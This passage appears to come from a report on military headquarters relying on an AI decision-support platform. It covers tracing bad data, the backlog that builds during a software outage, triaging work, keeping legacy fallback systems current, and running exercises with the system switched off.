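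Recovering from bad data requires records of where each product's data came from. If staff discover at noon that a feed went wrong at seven, they have to find every estimate, target and order that used it in those five hours. A platform that has stored those records can list them. Without those records, the cautious choice is to recheck the whole morning's work.

Cutting staff can make it harder to go back to working by hand when software fails. Suppose a small staff can handle 100 requests an hour with the software but only ten without it. If 80 requests arrive each hour and the software stops for six hours, staff complete 60 of the 480 requests and 420 are left waiting. Once the software is running again, staff can handle only 20 more requests an hour than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes another 21 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders who cut people and time from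 the process may make their forces less able to cope with a failure.

To prepare for losing its AI system, a headquarters could keep more people than it needs on a normal day, or decide in advance which work to drop. Dropping work is cheaper. Medical evacuation and warnings of incoming attack would come first, and most reports could wait. An army that switches off the six, eight or ten older systems MSS has replaced saves money but loses a fallback. Those systems are useful as a fallback only if someone keeps their data current.

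Exercises with the system switched off help most if they start without warning and continue until the saved picture of the battlefield is too old to use, perhaps for a full day. They also expose small gaps that the plans missed. For example, officers may remember how to run a battle from a paper map, but they will need a recent printed list of their own units' positions, which the platform must have produced before it was switched off.
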